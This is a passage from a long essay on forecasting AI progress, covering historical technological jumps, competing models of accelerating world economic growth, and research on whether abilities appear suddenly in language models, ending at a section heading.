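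Even the yearly rate depends on how the researchers calculate it. The 0.1% figure is an average of the rates for different trends. When AI Impacts pooled all the years in its data, it got about 0.02%, mainly because some trends include thousands of years with very few records.

### Sempere's survey of 50 technologies

In 2020 Sempere tried to avoid the selection problem by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology, whose editors presumably weren't looking for jumps. He read briefly about each technology and decided that 19 had made a jump, 13 might have, and 18 probably hadn't. He called the jumps in 12 of the 50 technologies (24%) "big". He guessed that a third of those would pass AI Impacts' stricter tests, which would leave 4 in 50, or 8%.

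This is a better sample, but Sempere measured much less carefully. He relied mostly on Wikipedia articles and his own impressions, and he acknowledged that someone interested in jumps might see too many of them. A Wikipedia list is also more likely to include technologies that changed the world, and these may have jumped more often than obscure ones.

A member of the AI Impacts team compared the two studies, which had eight technologies in common. Sempere had marked seven of the eight as plausible big jumps, and AI Impacts had confirmed three of those seven (43%), all large and robust. Sempere's guess of a third may therefore be slightly low, but seven cases are far too few to tell.

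The same researcher raised a more serious problem: Sempere's list mixed broad fields such as robotics with narrow technologies such as condoms. A broad field contains many separate trends, so it is likely to have a jump somewhere even if jumps are rare in each trend. When Sempere split his list into broad and narrow technologies, he found big jumps in 24% of each group. But the broad group had more medium-sized jumps, so he thought the objection might be partly right.

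Another critic doubted that the distinction between jumps and smooth progress was useful at all. The critic argued that a historian with enough hindsight and enough variables to choose from can make almost anything look continuous, and that a change may shock most people even when a few specialists have watched a number rise steadily for years. The critic wanted to ask whether governments and other large groups had time to react. That is a fair question about consequences, but Sempere and AI Impacts were asking how well a trend's past values predict the next one, and a smooth record still helps anyone watching it make that prediction.

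Sempere also suggested that GPT-3 might have been a jump, because it had ten times as many parameters as the largest model released a few months earlier. Critics replied that its performance had followed the known scaling laws, so any jump was in how much OpenAI spent. One critic calculated that if a government had revealed a secret trillion-dollar AI project when leading projects cost about $100 million, it would have been less than four years ahead of trend. Computation was growing fast enough to limit the lead to that, even with 10,000 times the spending.

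AI Impacts counts an advance as a jump only if it equals at least ten years of progress at the previous rate. That minimum is easy to pass when progress is slow. Before the pyramids, the tallest structures had grown by only 8 metres in several thousand years, so one pyramid could be thousands of years ahead of the trend. METR's time horizon doubles every seven months, so a ten-year jump would have to multiply it by about 145,000, taking AI systems from two-hour tasks to tasks that would take a person well over a century of full-time work. An increase from two hours to eight would equal only 14 months of progress, so a study using this definition would treat it as part of a smooth trend.

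## Whether economic growth came in phases or as one accelerating curve

The world economy has a much longer record than any single technology, and its growth has sped up. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, while a doubling in the early farming era took most of a thousand years. Some economists think growth was steady for very long periods and jumped to a faster rate a few times, most recently in the Industrial Revolution. Others think it accelerated all along, because a bigger economy produces more of whatever makes it grow.

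### Hanson's growth modes

The case for phases comes mainly from Robin Hanson, the economist who debated Yudkowsky in 2008. His *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000) fits curves to 54 estimates of world output over two million years. Nobody recorded output for most of that time, so Hanson relied largely on a series that the economist Brad De Long had derived from population estimates. Hanson measured output by how many people it could support at subsistence level.

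Hanson calls a long period of roughly constant exponential growth a growth mode. A new mode starts as a tiny sector growing quickly inside the old economy. The sector is too small to affect total growth for a long time, but eventually it makes up most of the economy, and total growth speeds up to match the sector's rate. Farming populations, for example, seem to have grown exponentially for several thousand years before farming overtook hunting.

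The simplest way to model this is to add the old and new sectors together. Hanson preferred a more flexible rule:

total output = (x^c + y^c)^(1/c)

Here x and y are the outputs of the old and new modes, and c sets how sharp the switch is. When c is 1, the formula simply adds x and y. Higher values suit modes that compete, as farming and hunting did for land. Values near zero make the switch very gradual and suit modes that help each other, as when better farming frees workers for factories. A model with three modes gave a close fit.

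| Mode | Doubling time | When it became the larger part | Growth in output due to the mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC (start of data) | About 480-fold |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | About 190-fold |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | At least 590-fold so far |

Industry has such a late date because c was estimated at 0.094 for the switch to industry, compared with 2.4 for the switch to farming. With these values, the growth rate took about 2,400 years, or fewer than three farming doublings, to go from a tenth to nine-tenths of the way through its change to the farming rate. The same portion of the change to the industrial rate takes about 430 years, or nearly 70 industrial doublings. World output was doubling only about every 15 years when Hanson wrote, which he attributed to the world being in the middle of a long, slow transition.

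That part of the model has predicted growth poorly since. Hanson's figures imply that the world economy should now be growing at nearly 6% a year and speeding up towards 12%, but it is growing at about 3%.

Hanson also fitted his models to data from before 1900 alone. A plain sum of four exponentials predicted that output would grow 35-fold over the next century, and it grew 37-fold. The three-mode version predicted only 22-fold growth, mainly because it put the switch to industry in about 2060. He concluded that the models were worse at predicting dates than growth rates. The accurate prediction is slightly weaker evidence for the method than it seems, since he knew what had happened in the 20th century when he chose the form of the curve.

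### Hanson's forecast of a fourth mode

Hanson predicted the next mode by assuming it would differ from industry about as much as earlier modes had differed from each other. He added the growth of animal brains as an earlier mode, with maximum brain size doubling about every 34 million years. Growth then became roughly 150 times faster with hunting, 250 times faster with farming and 140 times faster with industry. If the next mode sped up industry's 6.3-year doubling time by the same factors, the world economy would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks.

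The date of the next growth mode is much less certain. If the industrial era had ended after as much growth as the hunting or farming era, the next mode would have begun in 1976 or 1996. Other ways of counting give dates between 2067 and 2120.

How similar the three speed-ups look depends on the choice of model. The sum of four exponentials fits almost as well, with an average error of 1.8% compared with 1.7%. It splits the industrial era in two, with output doubling every 58 years from 1730 and every 15 years from 1903. The speed-ups in that model imply that the next doubling time could be anything from about three weeks to four years.

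Hanson's forecast doubling time also got shorter as he revised the paper. *Long-Run Growth Trends*, an announcement from June 1998, gave a range between one month and four years. By May 2000 he was writing about weeks, and his final abstract says the record "weakly suggests" a doubling time measured in days. The word "weakly" seems right, because the forecast relies on two changes in the human economy and a comparison with brain size.

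### Kremer's model of people and ideas

The idea of one accelerating curve has a clearer mechanism. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer proposed that population and technology had driven each other's growth for most of history. His argument has three steps.

First, land is limited, so each extra farmer adds less food than the last. In symbols, output is A·P^α, where A is technology, P is population and α is less than 1.

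Second, population grows until the average person has only enough to live on, as Thomas Malthus argued. Output per person is A·P^(α−1). If this stays at subsistence level, the population the land can feed is proportional to A^(1/(1−α)). When α is a half, for example, 1% better technology eventually supports about 2% more people.

Third, each person has the same small chance of thinking of something useful, and everyone can copy a good idea. Technology's growth rate is therefore proportional to the number of people, or q·P, where q is a constant. Together, the steps give

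P′/P = q·P/(1−α)

So a population twice as large grows at twice the percentage rate, which is hyperbolic growth with b = 1. If ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out, b is smaller, but growth still accelerates as long as b is above zero.

Kremer looked for evidence in societies that had lost contact with each other. Rising seas at the end of the last ice age separated Eurasia and Africa from the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. By 1500 these regions ranked in the same order in technology as in population, with Eurasia and Africa first and Tasmania last. This is what the model predicts, and is better evidence than another curve fitted to world totals. But there are very few cases, and the regions also differed in climate, crops and animals.

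Population size does much less to explain why the Industrial Revolution began in Britain, which had a small fraction of the population of China or India.

### The doomsday forecast for 13 November 2026

A famous forecast had already extended this kind of curve. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958. They argued that people, unlike most animals, can cooperate well enough for a larger population to grow faster. Their curve was

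population = 179 billion / (years left)^0.99

where "years left" counts down to a date in late 2026, give or take five and a half years. On that date the population becomes infinite. They named Friday 13 November, which was von Foerster's birthday. TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) reported that he didn't really believe the forecast and was using it to get attention.

The curve fitted the past well, with a typical error of about 7%, and for three decades it did well on the future too.

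| Year | Population on the curve (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 |

According to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026), the curve matched world population in the 1970s and 1980s more closely than many demographers' projections did, and population did not fall below the curve until about 1993. On 13 November 2026 there were about 8.3 billion people.

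The trend had broken much earlier. Population growth peaked at about 2.3% a year in 1963 (IBTimes UK, *End of the World Today?*, 2026), only three years after the forecast. By 1977 the curve implied growth of 2% a year, but actual growth had fallen to about 1.8%. The total stayed above the curve for another 16 years because growth in the 1950s and 1960s had been faster than the curve implied. Comparing growth rates could therefore have revealed the problem about 15 years earlier than comparing totals.

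Population growth slowed because people had fewer children. According to United Nations estimates, the average fell from 4.97 births per woman in the early 1950s to 2.47 in the late 2010s. More children were surviving, contraception was spreading, and families were moving to cities and spending more on each child's education. Von Foerster and his colleagues had written that the birth rate would have to fall by about half to stop this growth, and they expected that to be extraordinarily difficult. It has since fallen by slightly more than half, mostly through families' own choices.

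The second step in Kremer's account stopped working. Technology kept improving, but people used the extra output to live better instead of having more children. So the curve stopped holding even though the population had not hit any physical limit.

### Roodman's model of world output

The failure of a population forecast doesn't settle what will happen to output, which can keep growing as people get richer. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, fitted a hyperbolic model to world output and allowed for chance. In simplified form,

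growth rate = s·Y^b + δ + random shock

where Y is world output, s and b are constants, and δ is the rate at which the economy would shrink without new investment. If a plague delays an invention, the economy is smaller afterwards and therefore grows more slowly, so a shock can affect the whole of later history. The model produces a range of possible histories instead of one smooth curve.

Roodman's preferred version of the model starts in 10,000 BC and gives b = 0.55, so each doubling of the economy raises its growth rate by about 46%. In half of the simulated futures, the economy reaches infinite size by 2047. Other choices of data move that date to between 2041 and 2060. In the model, the chance that the economy never reaches infinite size is about 1 in 10^69.

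Roodman concludes that the world economy is less stable than the past two centuries make it look. Growth could surge, most plausibly because of AI, or the economy could collapse by using up something it depends on. He doesn't believe that output will become infinite. An explosion is nearly certain if the equation stays true, but the population forecast failed because it made that same assumption.

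There are already signs that it has stopped being true. For the curve to reach infinity in 2047, output should have been growing about 6.5% a year in 2019, but growth had averaged about 3.7% since 2000. Starting from that slower rate with the same b would move the date to about 2068.

The date also depends on which part of history a forecaster uses. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* extrapolated from several periods separately. The trend from 0 to 500 AD reached infinity sometime between 1700 and 2000, the trend from 500 to 1000 AD in about 2100, and the trend from 1300 to 1950 in the late 20th century. Someone with good data could have seen from any of these periods that growth was speeding up, but would have learned little about when the acceleration would end.

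### Whether the Industrial Revolution was a break

Hanson also fitted a hyperbola. It reached infinity in 2004 and had an average error of 10%, far larger than the error of his growth modes. People who prefer the hyperbola reply that he gave the modes many more adjustable numbers, and that they see no clear break where a new mode should begin.

The two sides debated online after an essay discussed AI as the possible cause of a third great transition. The essay's author defended phases, pointing out that income per person in Britain and the United States had grown at a roughly constant rate for two centuries. Under a hyperbolic model, this steadiness would be a coincidence.

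The main critic of the claim that growth was constant thought it was overstated. British income per person rose from £2,300 in 1800 to £4,900 in 1900 and £24,400 in 2000, adjusted for inflation. It roughly doubled in the first century and grew fivefold in the second, so its growth rate more than doubled.

The critic then cited older British figures, in which total output grew by about 0.6% a year from 1476 to 1781 and by about 2% a year from then until the early 1900s. At 0.6% a year, output doubles in about 115 years, compared with 909 years in Hanson's farming mode. So Britain was growing about eight times as fast as a typical farming economy three centuries before it had factories. Some of this growth may have been recovery from the Black Death, but the critic said growth was still fast when measured from the peak before the plague.

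These figures changed the author's mind somewhat. The author had dated the start of the industrial phase to the first half of the 17th century, partly because British income per person broke from its trend in the middle of that century. But total output showed no such break, and the English Civil War could have distorted the income figures. The author accepted that the British record was evidence for a smoother model and against phases, and said the overall picture was less clear than it had seemed.

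The author and the critic did not settle the question of adjustable parameters. The critic counted eight in the model with three exponentials, enough to fit almost any smooth history, and the author sketched a version with five. Roodman's model needs only four, and the critic suspected that Hanson's modes would fit random histories generated from it about as well as they fit the real one. As a fair test, the critic proposed fitting both models to the data available at the start of each century and comparing their forecasts for the next hundred years. The critic expected the hyperbolic model to win, and the author wasn't sure. Neither reported a full result.

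Growth since about 1960 fits both the hyperbolic model and Hanson's three-mode model poorly, because both predict that it should have kept accelerating. Hanson's model predicts this because it treats the switch to industry as only half complete at that point. A simpler phase model, in which industrial growth had already settled at about 3% a year, fits this period best.

The British record seems to rule out a sudden break in the 18th century, but not a slow change from one phase to another. Hanson's own fit has a transition lasting more than four centuries. A phase change that slow is very hard to tell from a smooth curve, even with good data.

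### Why the ancient data can't decide

The historical data are poor. *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (Garfinkel, 2020) examined the claim that growth sped up as the economy got larger, from the start of farming until the 20th century. In the discussion that followed, Garfinkel said that population estimates for most of the world were guesses even for the period from 1500 to 1800. As late as the 1970s, estimates of China's population at the time differed by up to 15%.

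Roodman's account of the sources shows that the older figures are much less certain. The database he uses as a guide to uncertainty gives a margin of error for population of 25% either way in 1700, 75% in the year 1 and 100% in 10,000 BC. The many published series look more reliable than they are, because authors have often copied or adjusted each other's figures. Output is even harder to estimate, and for many dates before 1500 Roodman had to assume that income per person had risen in step with population.

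One of Hanson's two population estimates for the period before 10,000 BC is probably wrong by a factor of about 20. He used half a million people for around 750,000 BC. Roodman checked the original calculation and found that its assumptions about land and population density gave 9.65 million. That is more than twice the estimate for 10,000 BC, which would mean the population shrank over hundreds of thousands of years. The hunting mode's doubling time of 224,000 years is therefore not much better than a guess.

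Garfinkel ran a regression on population estimates up to 1700 and found that b was between about −0.2 and 0.5. Zero means exponential growth and 0.5 means strongly hyperbolic growth, so the result is consistent with both. He added that even a clearer result wouldn't have meant much, because the data are so bad.

Paul Christiano replied that the broad comparison was stronger evidence than the regression. If output grew fivefold between the year 0 and 1700, the same rate would imply 13,000-fold growth over the previous 10,000 years, far more than anyone believes. So growth must have sped up at some point before 1700. But he also showed that the size of the speed-up depends heavily on the estimate for year 0. If that estimate was too low and output only doubled between 0 and 1500, the same calculation gives about 100-fold growth over the earlier 10,000 years, which is much more plausible.

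Roodman tested how errors in the old figures affected his forecast by raising them all by their margins of uncertainty and then lowering them. The median date stayed between 2043 and 2050, so his result depends little on the general level of the ancient estimates. The test can't show whether growth was smooth or came in bursts, because that depends on how the errors differ from one century to the next.

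He also told Garfinkel that the growth record might be "best seen as episodic". When he fitted his model only to data up to 1700, it gave about a 10% chance of output as high as the world reached in 1820, which is mildly surprising but not enough to reject the model. He was interested in the radiocarbon evidence Garfinkel had gathered, which suggests that population surged in different regions at different times as farming took hold. Some archaeologists doubt that counts of radiocarbon dates reliably indicate population.

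Garfinkel finds phases about as plausible as noisy hyperbolic growth, partly because of what historians say about the causes of the Industrial Revolution. He cites the economic historian Robert Allen, who argues that expanding trade made English wages unusually high while coal was unusually cheap. Factory owners therefore had a strong reason to invent machines that saved labour and burned coal. On this account, growth reached a tipping point in England and then spread. Christiano doesn't think a long list of causes supports a sudden break, because many separate causes would usually arrive at different times and produce gradual change. Garfinkel replies that the causes may have triggered one another.

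### What each view implies for AI

In Kremer's model, growth stopped accelerating when extra output no longer led to extra people. AI might restore the link if AI systems could do the work people do, including research. Companies could then spend extra output on chips to run more of these systems, which would produce more ideas and more output. A similar loop might start earlier inside AI companies, where AI systems already help develop their successors.

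Renewed acceleration could still be slow at first. If world growth began accelerating again from 3% a year, with Roodman's b of 0.55, it would reach 6% after about 30 years, 12% after 45 and 30% after 55. But a company can copy an AI system much faster than parents can raise a child, so growth might accelerate far more quickly than when it depended on human births. It would accelerate less if some essential work still needed people. We can't estimate the size of either effect from the historical value of b.

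A report from Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker where Roodman worked, reaches a similar view without relying on a date predicted by a fitted curve. Output per person in the leading economies has grown by about 2% a year since 1900, with no sign of speeding up. The report still considers it plausible that sufficiently advanced AI could raise world economic growth above 30% a year, because some standard economic models predict this once machines can replace workers.

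If Hanson is right, steady growth tells us very little about when the next mode will begin. The essay on AI and phases tries to estimate this from the two completed modes, which lasted 8.9 and 7.5 doublings, and the ten or so doublings of the industrial era. Under its preferred assumption, there is about a 30% chance that the industrial phase will end within the next five doublings, or roughly a century. One reader objected that the two past transitions might have had nothing in common, so calling them phases could suggest a pattern that isn't there. That seems a good reason to distrust the 30% estimate, but it doesn't support expecting that growth will never change again.

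Hanson's model also doesn't imply that AI will cause the next mode. He suggests looking for candidates among small things that are already growing at the new pace. For example, the number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when the world economy took about a century to double. Computer hardware was improving even faster when he wrote. But he notes that most fast-growing sectors slow as they become large, so rapid growth in AI spending wouldn't be enough to identify a new mode.

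The two views differ most in how much warning people would get from economic statistics. In an example from Hanson, a new growth mode first becomes noticeable in 2041, when it makes world growth 6% faster, so that 3% growth becomes about 3.2%. The year before, the effect is less than a tenth of that. By 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years. Hanson's later post, *Testing My Growth Model*, also puts the change within a span of about five years.

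Christiano gives a less extreme example, in which an automated part of the economy doubles every one or two years. When it makes up a tenth of the economy, it adds about five percentage points to annual growth, and a year or two later it adds ten. Total growth would look fairly normal before then, so forecasters would need to measure the automated part separately.

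## Whether abilities appear suddenly in neural networks

A language model's loss falls smoothly as developers use larger networks and more text. But particular abilities, such as adding three-digit numbers, seem to be missing from small models and then to appear in larger ones with little warning for forecasters.

### The claim of emergent abilities

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They argue that nobody could have predicted such an ability by extrapolating the smaller models' scores. They adapted the definition from Steinhardt, who had drawn on Anderson's essay.

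"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" collected dozens of cases of sudden improvement from published results. In many of them, a model saw a few worked examples and then had to solve a new problem. Scores stayed at the level of guessing as training computation increased, then rose. GPT-3's arithmetic scores, for instance, stayed close to zero over several orders of magnitude of computation and rose sharply at 13 billion parameters.

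| Ability | Model | Parameters when it appeared | Training computation (operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10^22 |
| Adding and subtracting four- and five-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10^23 |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10^23 |
| Doing better at maths word problems by writing out the steps | LaMDA | 68 billion | 1.3 × 10^23 |
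| TruthfulQA (answering questions truthfully) | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10^23 |
| Word in Context (whether a word means the same in two sentences) | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10^24 |

Results on the Word in Context benchmark show how a flat curve can mislead people. GPT-3 did no better than guessing at any size, and its developers suspected the network's design or its training objective. The largest version of Google's later model PaLM, which had broadly the same design, beat guessing, so greater scale was enough. But nobody knows whether the ability arrived suddenly or grew gradually between the two largest versions of PaLM, because the smaller of them, with 62 billion parameters, used only about a tenth as much computation as the larger.

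The model size at which an ability appears isn't fixed. The 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM did better than chance on 14 tasks where the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 was near chance, possibly because PaLM had better training data. Following written instructions at first seemed to need a model with 68 billion parameters, but another team soon got similar behaviour from one with 11 billion. These thresholds therefore differ from the k = 1 threshold of a nuclear pile, which doesn't depend on the engineers' skill.

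### How all-or-nothing scoring can create a jump

The best-known objection is *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), in which Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argue that models often improve smoothly and that the scoring makes the improvement look sudden.

Suppose an answer is 50 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word) and earns a point only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, and its mistakes are independent, the chance of a perfect answer is p^50. At 90% accuracy per token, 0.5% of answers are fully right. At 95% it is 8%, and at 99% it is 61%. Over the same range, the average number of wrong tokens per answer falls from 5 to 2.5 to 0.5, which looks like ordinary progress.

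Small tests exaggerate the effect. On a test of 100 questions, a model that gets 0.5% of them right will score zero about 60% of the time, and a chart will then show it as having no ability.

Schaeffer and his colleagues checked this on GPT-3 models, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. The jump appeared when they counted only fully correct answers and disappeared when they counted the wrong tokens in the same outputs. With more test questions, they could detect that even the smallest model did better than chance. They also deliberately produced jumps in image-recognition networks that were improving smoothly, by giving credit only when a network classified every image in a set correctly.

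### Which jumps the objection explains

The objection works well for arithmetic and other tasks with long, exact answers. Wei and colleagues had already considered it and called it incomplete, because jumps also occur on multiple-choice tasks, where the answer is a single letter and small errors can't build up.

Schaeffer and colleagues reply that multiple-choice scoring is also all-or-nothing. On a question with two options, a model that raises its probability for the right answer from 49% to 51% goes from no credit to full credit. When they rescored Google's LaMDA models with the Brier score, which measures how far a model's probabilities are from the right answer, the jumps disappeared.

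The choice of metric doesn't explain every apparent jump. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found that MMLU scores stayed at chance until pretraining loss had fallen to about 2.2, then improved. They found the same threshold when they used the Brier score, which is a continuous metric.

Schaeffer and colleagues also report that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, appeared under just two scoring rules, exact match and multiple choice. This is not decisive evidence that the scoring rules create the jumps, because if most of the tests use those two rules, most of the jumps would appear under them anyway. The paper claims only that some of the published emergent abilities look like products of the analysis, not that language models can't have them.

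Even where the objection is right, the jump can matter to users. A computer command with one wrong token may do nothing, so someone who relies on the model will see it go from useless to useful over a small range of per-token accuracy. In such cases, forecasters can anticipate the jump by predicting per-token accuracy and then calculating how often whole answers will be right.

Predicting whether a model will complete a task from its per-token accuracy gets harder as tasks get longer. For a 1,000-token answer, 99.8% accuracy per token gives a perfect answer 14% of the time, and 99.9% gives one 37% of the time. A forecaster would have to predict per-token accuracy to within a tenth of a percentage point, and also know how errors cluster and how often the model catches its own mistakes.

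### Grokking

Researchers have also seen sudden changes within a single training run, where model size stays the same. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small networks on arithmetic tables with some entries missing. One network was trained on division modulo 97, in which numbers wrap round like hours on a clock. It saw half the table and mastered that half within 1,000 training steps, but it was very poor at filling in the other half until about step 100,000. By about step 1,000,000 it was nearly perfect.

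This happened mostly when the network had barely enough examples to learn from. For one operation, each 1% of the table removed from the training data lengthened the wait by 40–50%, so removing 5% would make it roughly six times as long. With plenty of data, performance on seen and unseen entries rose more or less together.

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) examines the inner workings of a network that had learned addition modulo 113, where 100 + 20 is 7. The network was trained on 30% of the possible sums. It quickly got all of those right, and after about 10,000 passes through them it got nearly all the others right too.

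The network had learned to treat numbers as angles on a circle. To add a and b, it combines their angles, then gives each possible answer c a score of

cos(w(a + b − c))

where w is the angle between one number and the next. The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct. One circle isn't enough, because some wrong answers score almost as well. On one of the network's circles, an answer that is 8 too high gets 0.998. The network mainly uses five circles with different values of w, and if all five count equally, the right answer gets 5 and the one that is 8 too high gets 1.4.

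Once Nanda and colleagues knew the method, they could measure its growth. In one test, they kept only those five circles to see how well the method worked by itself. In another, they removed only the circles to see how well the network could answer its training questions without them. Both measures changed continuously before the jump in accuracy.

They divide training into three phases. The network first memorises its examples, then builds the general method while still relying on memory. Finally, weight decay, a training rule that constantly shrinks the network's weights, removes the memorised answers, which take more weight to store than the general method does. Accuracy jumps only in this last phase. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) explains that until then, noise from the memorised answers drowns out the general method.

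Weight decay may not fully explain grokking. Nanda and colleagues saw no grokking without weight decay or similar regularization, but the million-step run by Power and colleagues used no weight decay. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) also produced grokking on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on arithmetic. The delay seems to depend more on the training setup than on the task.

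Grokking is good evidence that gradual changes can lie beneath a sudden one. But Nanda and colleagues worked out what to measure by analyzing a network that had already made the jump, so forecasters can't use the same method for an ability that no network has yet.

### Induction heads

The clearest sudden change in ordinary language models involves a simple method of copying. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic studied 34 language models, many of them at successive points in training. Early in training, most of the models went through a short period in which they got much better at using earlier text in a passage, which produced a visible bump in the loss curve.

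The trick needs two attention heads, which are parts of the network that bring information forward from earlier tokens. Suppose "Leo Szilard" appears in a passage and "Leo" appears again later. When the model first reads "Szilard", one head records that the previous word was "Leo". At the second "Leo", another head searches for a position with that record, finds "Szilard", and makes it the likely next word. This second head, called an induction head, has to be in a later layer because it uses the first head's record, and models with only one layer don't go through the change.

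The need for two heads helps explain why the change is sudden. The first head's record helps little with copying until the second head can use it, and the second head has nothing to use until the first one works. Training therefore rewards each head only weakly until the other begins to form.

Olsson and colleagues measured the change by comparing how well a model predicts the 500th token of a passage with how well it predicts the 50th. The gap opened during the sudden change and then stayed about the same for the rest of training, in small and large models alike. When they altered the network's design so that one layer was enough to form the heads, one-layer models went through the change as well. This is strong evidence that the heads cause the improvement in small models. For larger models, they mostly showed that the two appeared together.

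### Why identical training runs can differ

Most charts of ability against size use one model of each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) instead trained hundreds of small networks. Those of the same size differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training data. The researchers trained the networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the networks fell into two groups, one that did well and one that mostly failed.

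As networks got bigger, the share that succeeded rose gradually, but this can look like a jump to someone who trains only one network of each size. Suppose the chance of success at five sizes is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, and a successful network scores 90 while a failed one scores 0. The average score rises evenly from 9 to 81, but a developer who trains one network of each size might well get scores of 0, 0, 0, 90 and 90.

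Zhao and colleagues did find one real threshold. No network could do the longer sums until it had three layers, or a width of two attention heads. But the typical network began to succeed only at larger sizes, so a chart of single runs would have put the threshold too high.

They found the same split in a real language model. They reset the last layers of Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has half a billion parameters, and retrained it 80 times on a mixture of news and MMLU questions. When MMLU made up 5% of the mixture, nearly every copy scored close to zero. At 10% the copies split into two groups, and above 20% they all did at least about as well as guessing. A version three times larger reached that level consistently at 10%.

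The two groups remained when the researchers measured loss on the MMLU questions instead of accuracy, so all-or-nothing scoring didn't cause the split. Loss on the training text, however, varied smoothly across the copies without splitting into groups. The failed copies scored near zero because they didn't give valid multiple-choice answers, so the jump came more from learning the test's format than from gaining knowledge.

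*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) followed the process over time in Pythia, a family of language models with saved copies from throughout training. The study covered ten runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. In one test, the model had to continue a repeated sequence. All the runs at the two largest sizes learned to do this, but some of the smaller ones never did. When a model learned it varied a lot between runs, though larger models usually learned it sooner.

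Shortly before a model learned the task, some of its attention heads changed from attending almost evenly to all the earlier text to attending to the few tokens that mattered. To test whether this change caused the improvement, the researchers took the attention patterns of 16 heads from just after the change and put them into a copy of the model saved just before it. The earlier copy then reached most of the later one's performance.

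"Abrupt" here means that the change happened between one saved copy of the model and the next. For most of training, the copies were 1,000 steps apart, or about 0.7% of the run, so the change may have been gradual over those steps. The models are also tiny by current standards, and nobody can afford to train a leading model eighty times to see how much the results vary.

Random starting conditions matter in grokking too. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) attributes the circles a network ends up using to a "lottery ticket" mechanism, in which the random initial weights give some circles a head start.

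*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, finds that finer scoring smooths some jumps in ability but leaves others, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness as contested. Newer experiments suggest that both sides were partly right. In small models, at least, a single training run can gain an ability suddenly, even under fine-grained scoring, while the chance that a run gains it rises smoothly with model size. A forecast for one future model should therefore be a probability, even if the trend across many models is perfectly regular.

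### Attempts to predict the jumps

Du and colleagues suggested using loss instead of model size. They trained models with 1.5 billion, 6 billion and 32 billion parameters and found that models with the same loss got about the same scores, whatever their size. This makes the threshold easier to describe, because a small model with a lot of training and a large one with less cross it at the same loss. But it doesn't predict where the threshold will be for a new task. They found the threshold of 2.2 by looking at models that had already crossed it, and loss figures from different companies aren't comparable unless the models use the same text and the same way of dividing it into tokens. The Qwen experiments also suggest that near a threshold, copies with similar training loss can get very different scores.

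Charlie Snell and colleagues came closer to a real forecast in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024). Fine-tuning gives a trained model extra training on a particular task. A model slightly too weak to do a task may manage it after fine-tuning, and with more examples, even weaker models may succeed. Snell and colleagues fine-tuned small models on different numbers of examples and recorded how the threshold for success moved. They then extrapolated to zero examples to estimate when models would start to succeed without fine-tuning.

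In the best cases, this method correctly predicted whether models trained with up to four times as much computation would have the ability. Training computation has been growing four- to fivefold a year, so this gives 10 to 12 months' notice. Snell and colleagues tested the method on benchmarks that larger models could already do, which makes it easier to choose a method that works.

Ethan Caballero and colleagues, in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022), proposed a formula that lets a scaling curve bend. With one bend, it is

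y = a + b·x^(−c₀) · (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁f)

where y is the error, x is the scale, d is where the bend comes, c₁ is how much the slope changes there, and f is how gradual the bend is. The other letters are constants. The formula fits many curves that ordinary scaling laws can't, including the sharp turn in networks learning arithmetic, and it often extrapolated better than earlier formulas.

How far ahead it can predict depends on how sharp the bend is. The bend is sharp when c₁ = 1 and f = 0.1, for example. At 90% of the scale where the bend occurs, the part of the error that can still shrink is then 3% lower than it would be without the bend, which a careful forecaster might notice. At half that scale the difference is 0.01%, too small to detect in noisy results. Caballero and colleagues likewise concluded that if the bend is sharp enough, even unlimited data from well below it can't show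 where it is.

OpenAI made the most impressive published forecast. Before it finished training GPT-4 in 2022, it predicted how well the model would do on a set of programming problems by extrapolating from models trained with at most a thousandth of the computation. The prediction was close. At the recent rate of growth, a thousandfold increase in training computation takes about four and a half years.

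But OpenAI restricted the forecast to problems that every smaller model could solve at least once in many attempts. It was therefore extending success rates that were already above zero, the case in which extrapolation should work according to Schaeffer's argument. OpenAI had no such rate to extend for problems that the small models never solved.

All of these methods were developed for the stage in which a model learns to predict text. None has a published record of predicting what a model can do after the long reinforcement learning that developers now add.

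### Why a smooth loss doesn't date an ability

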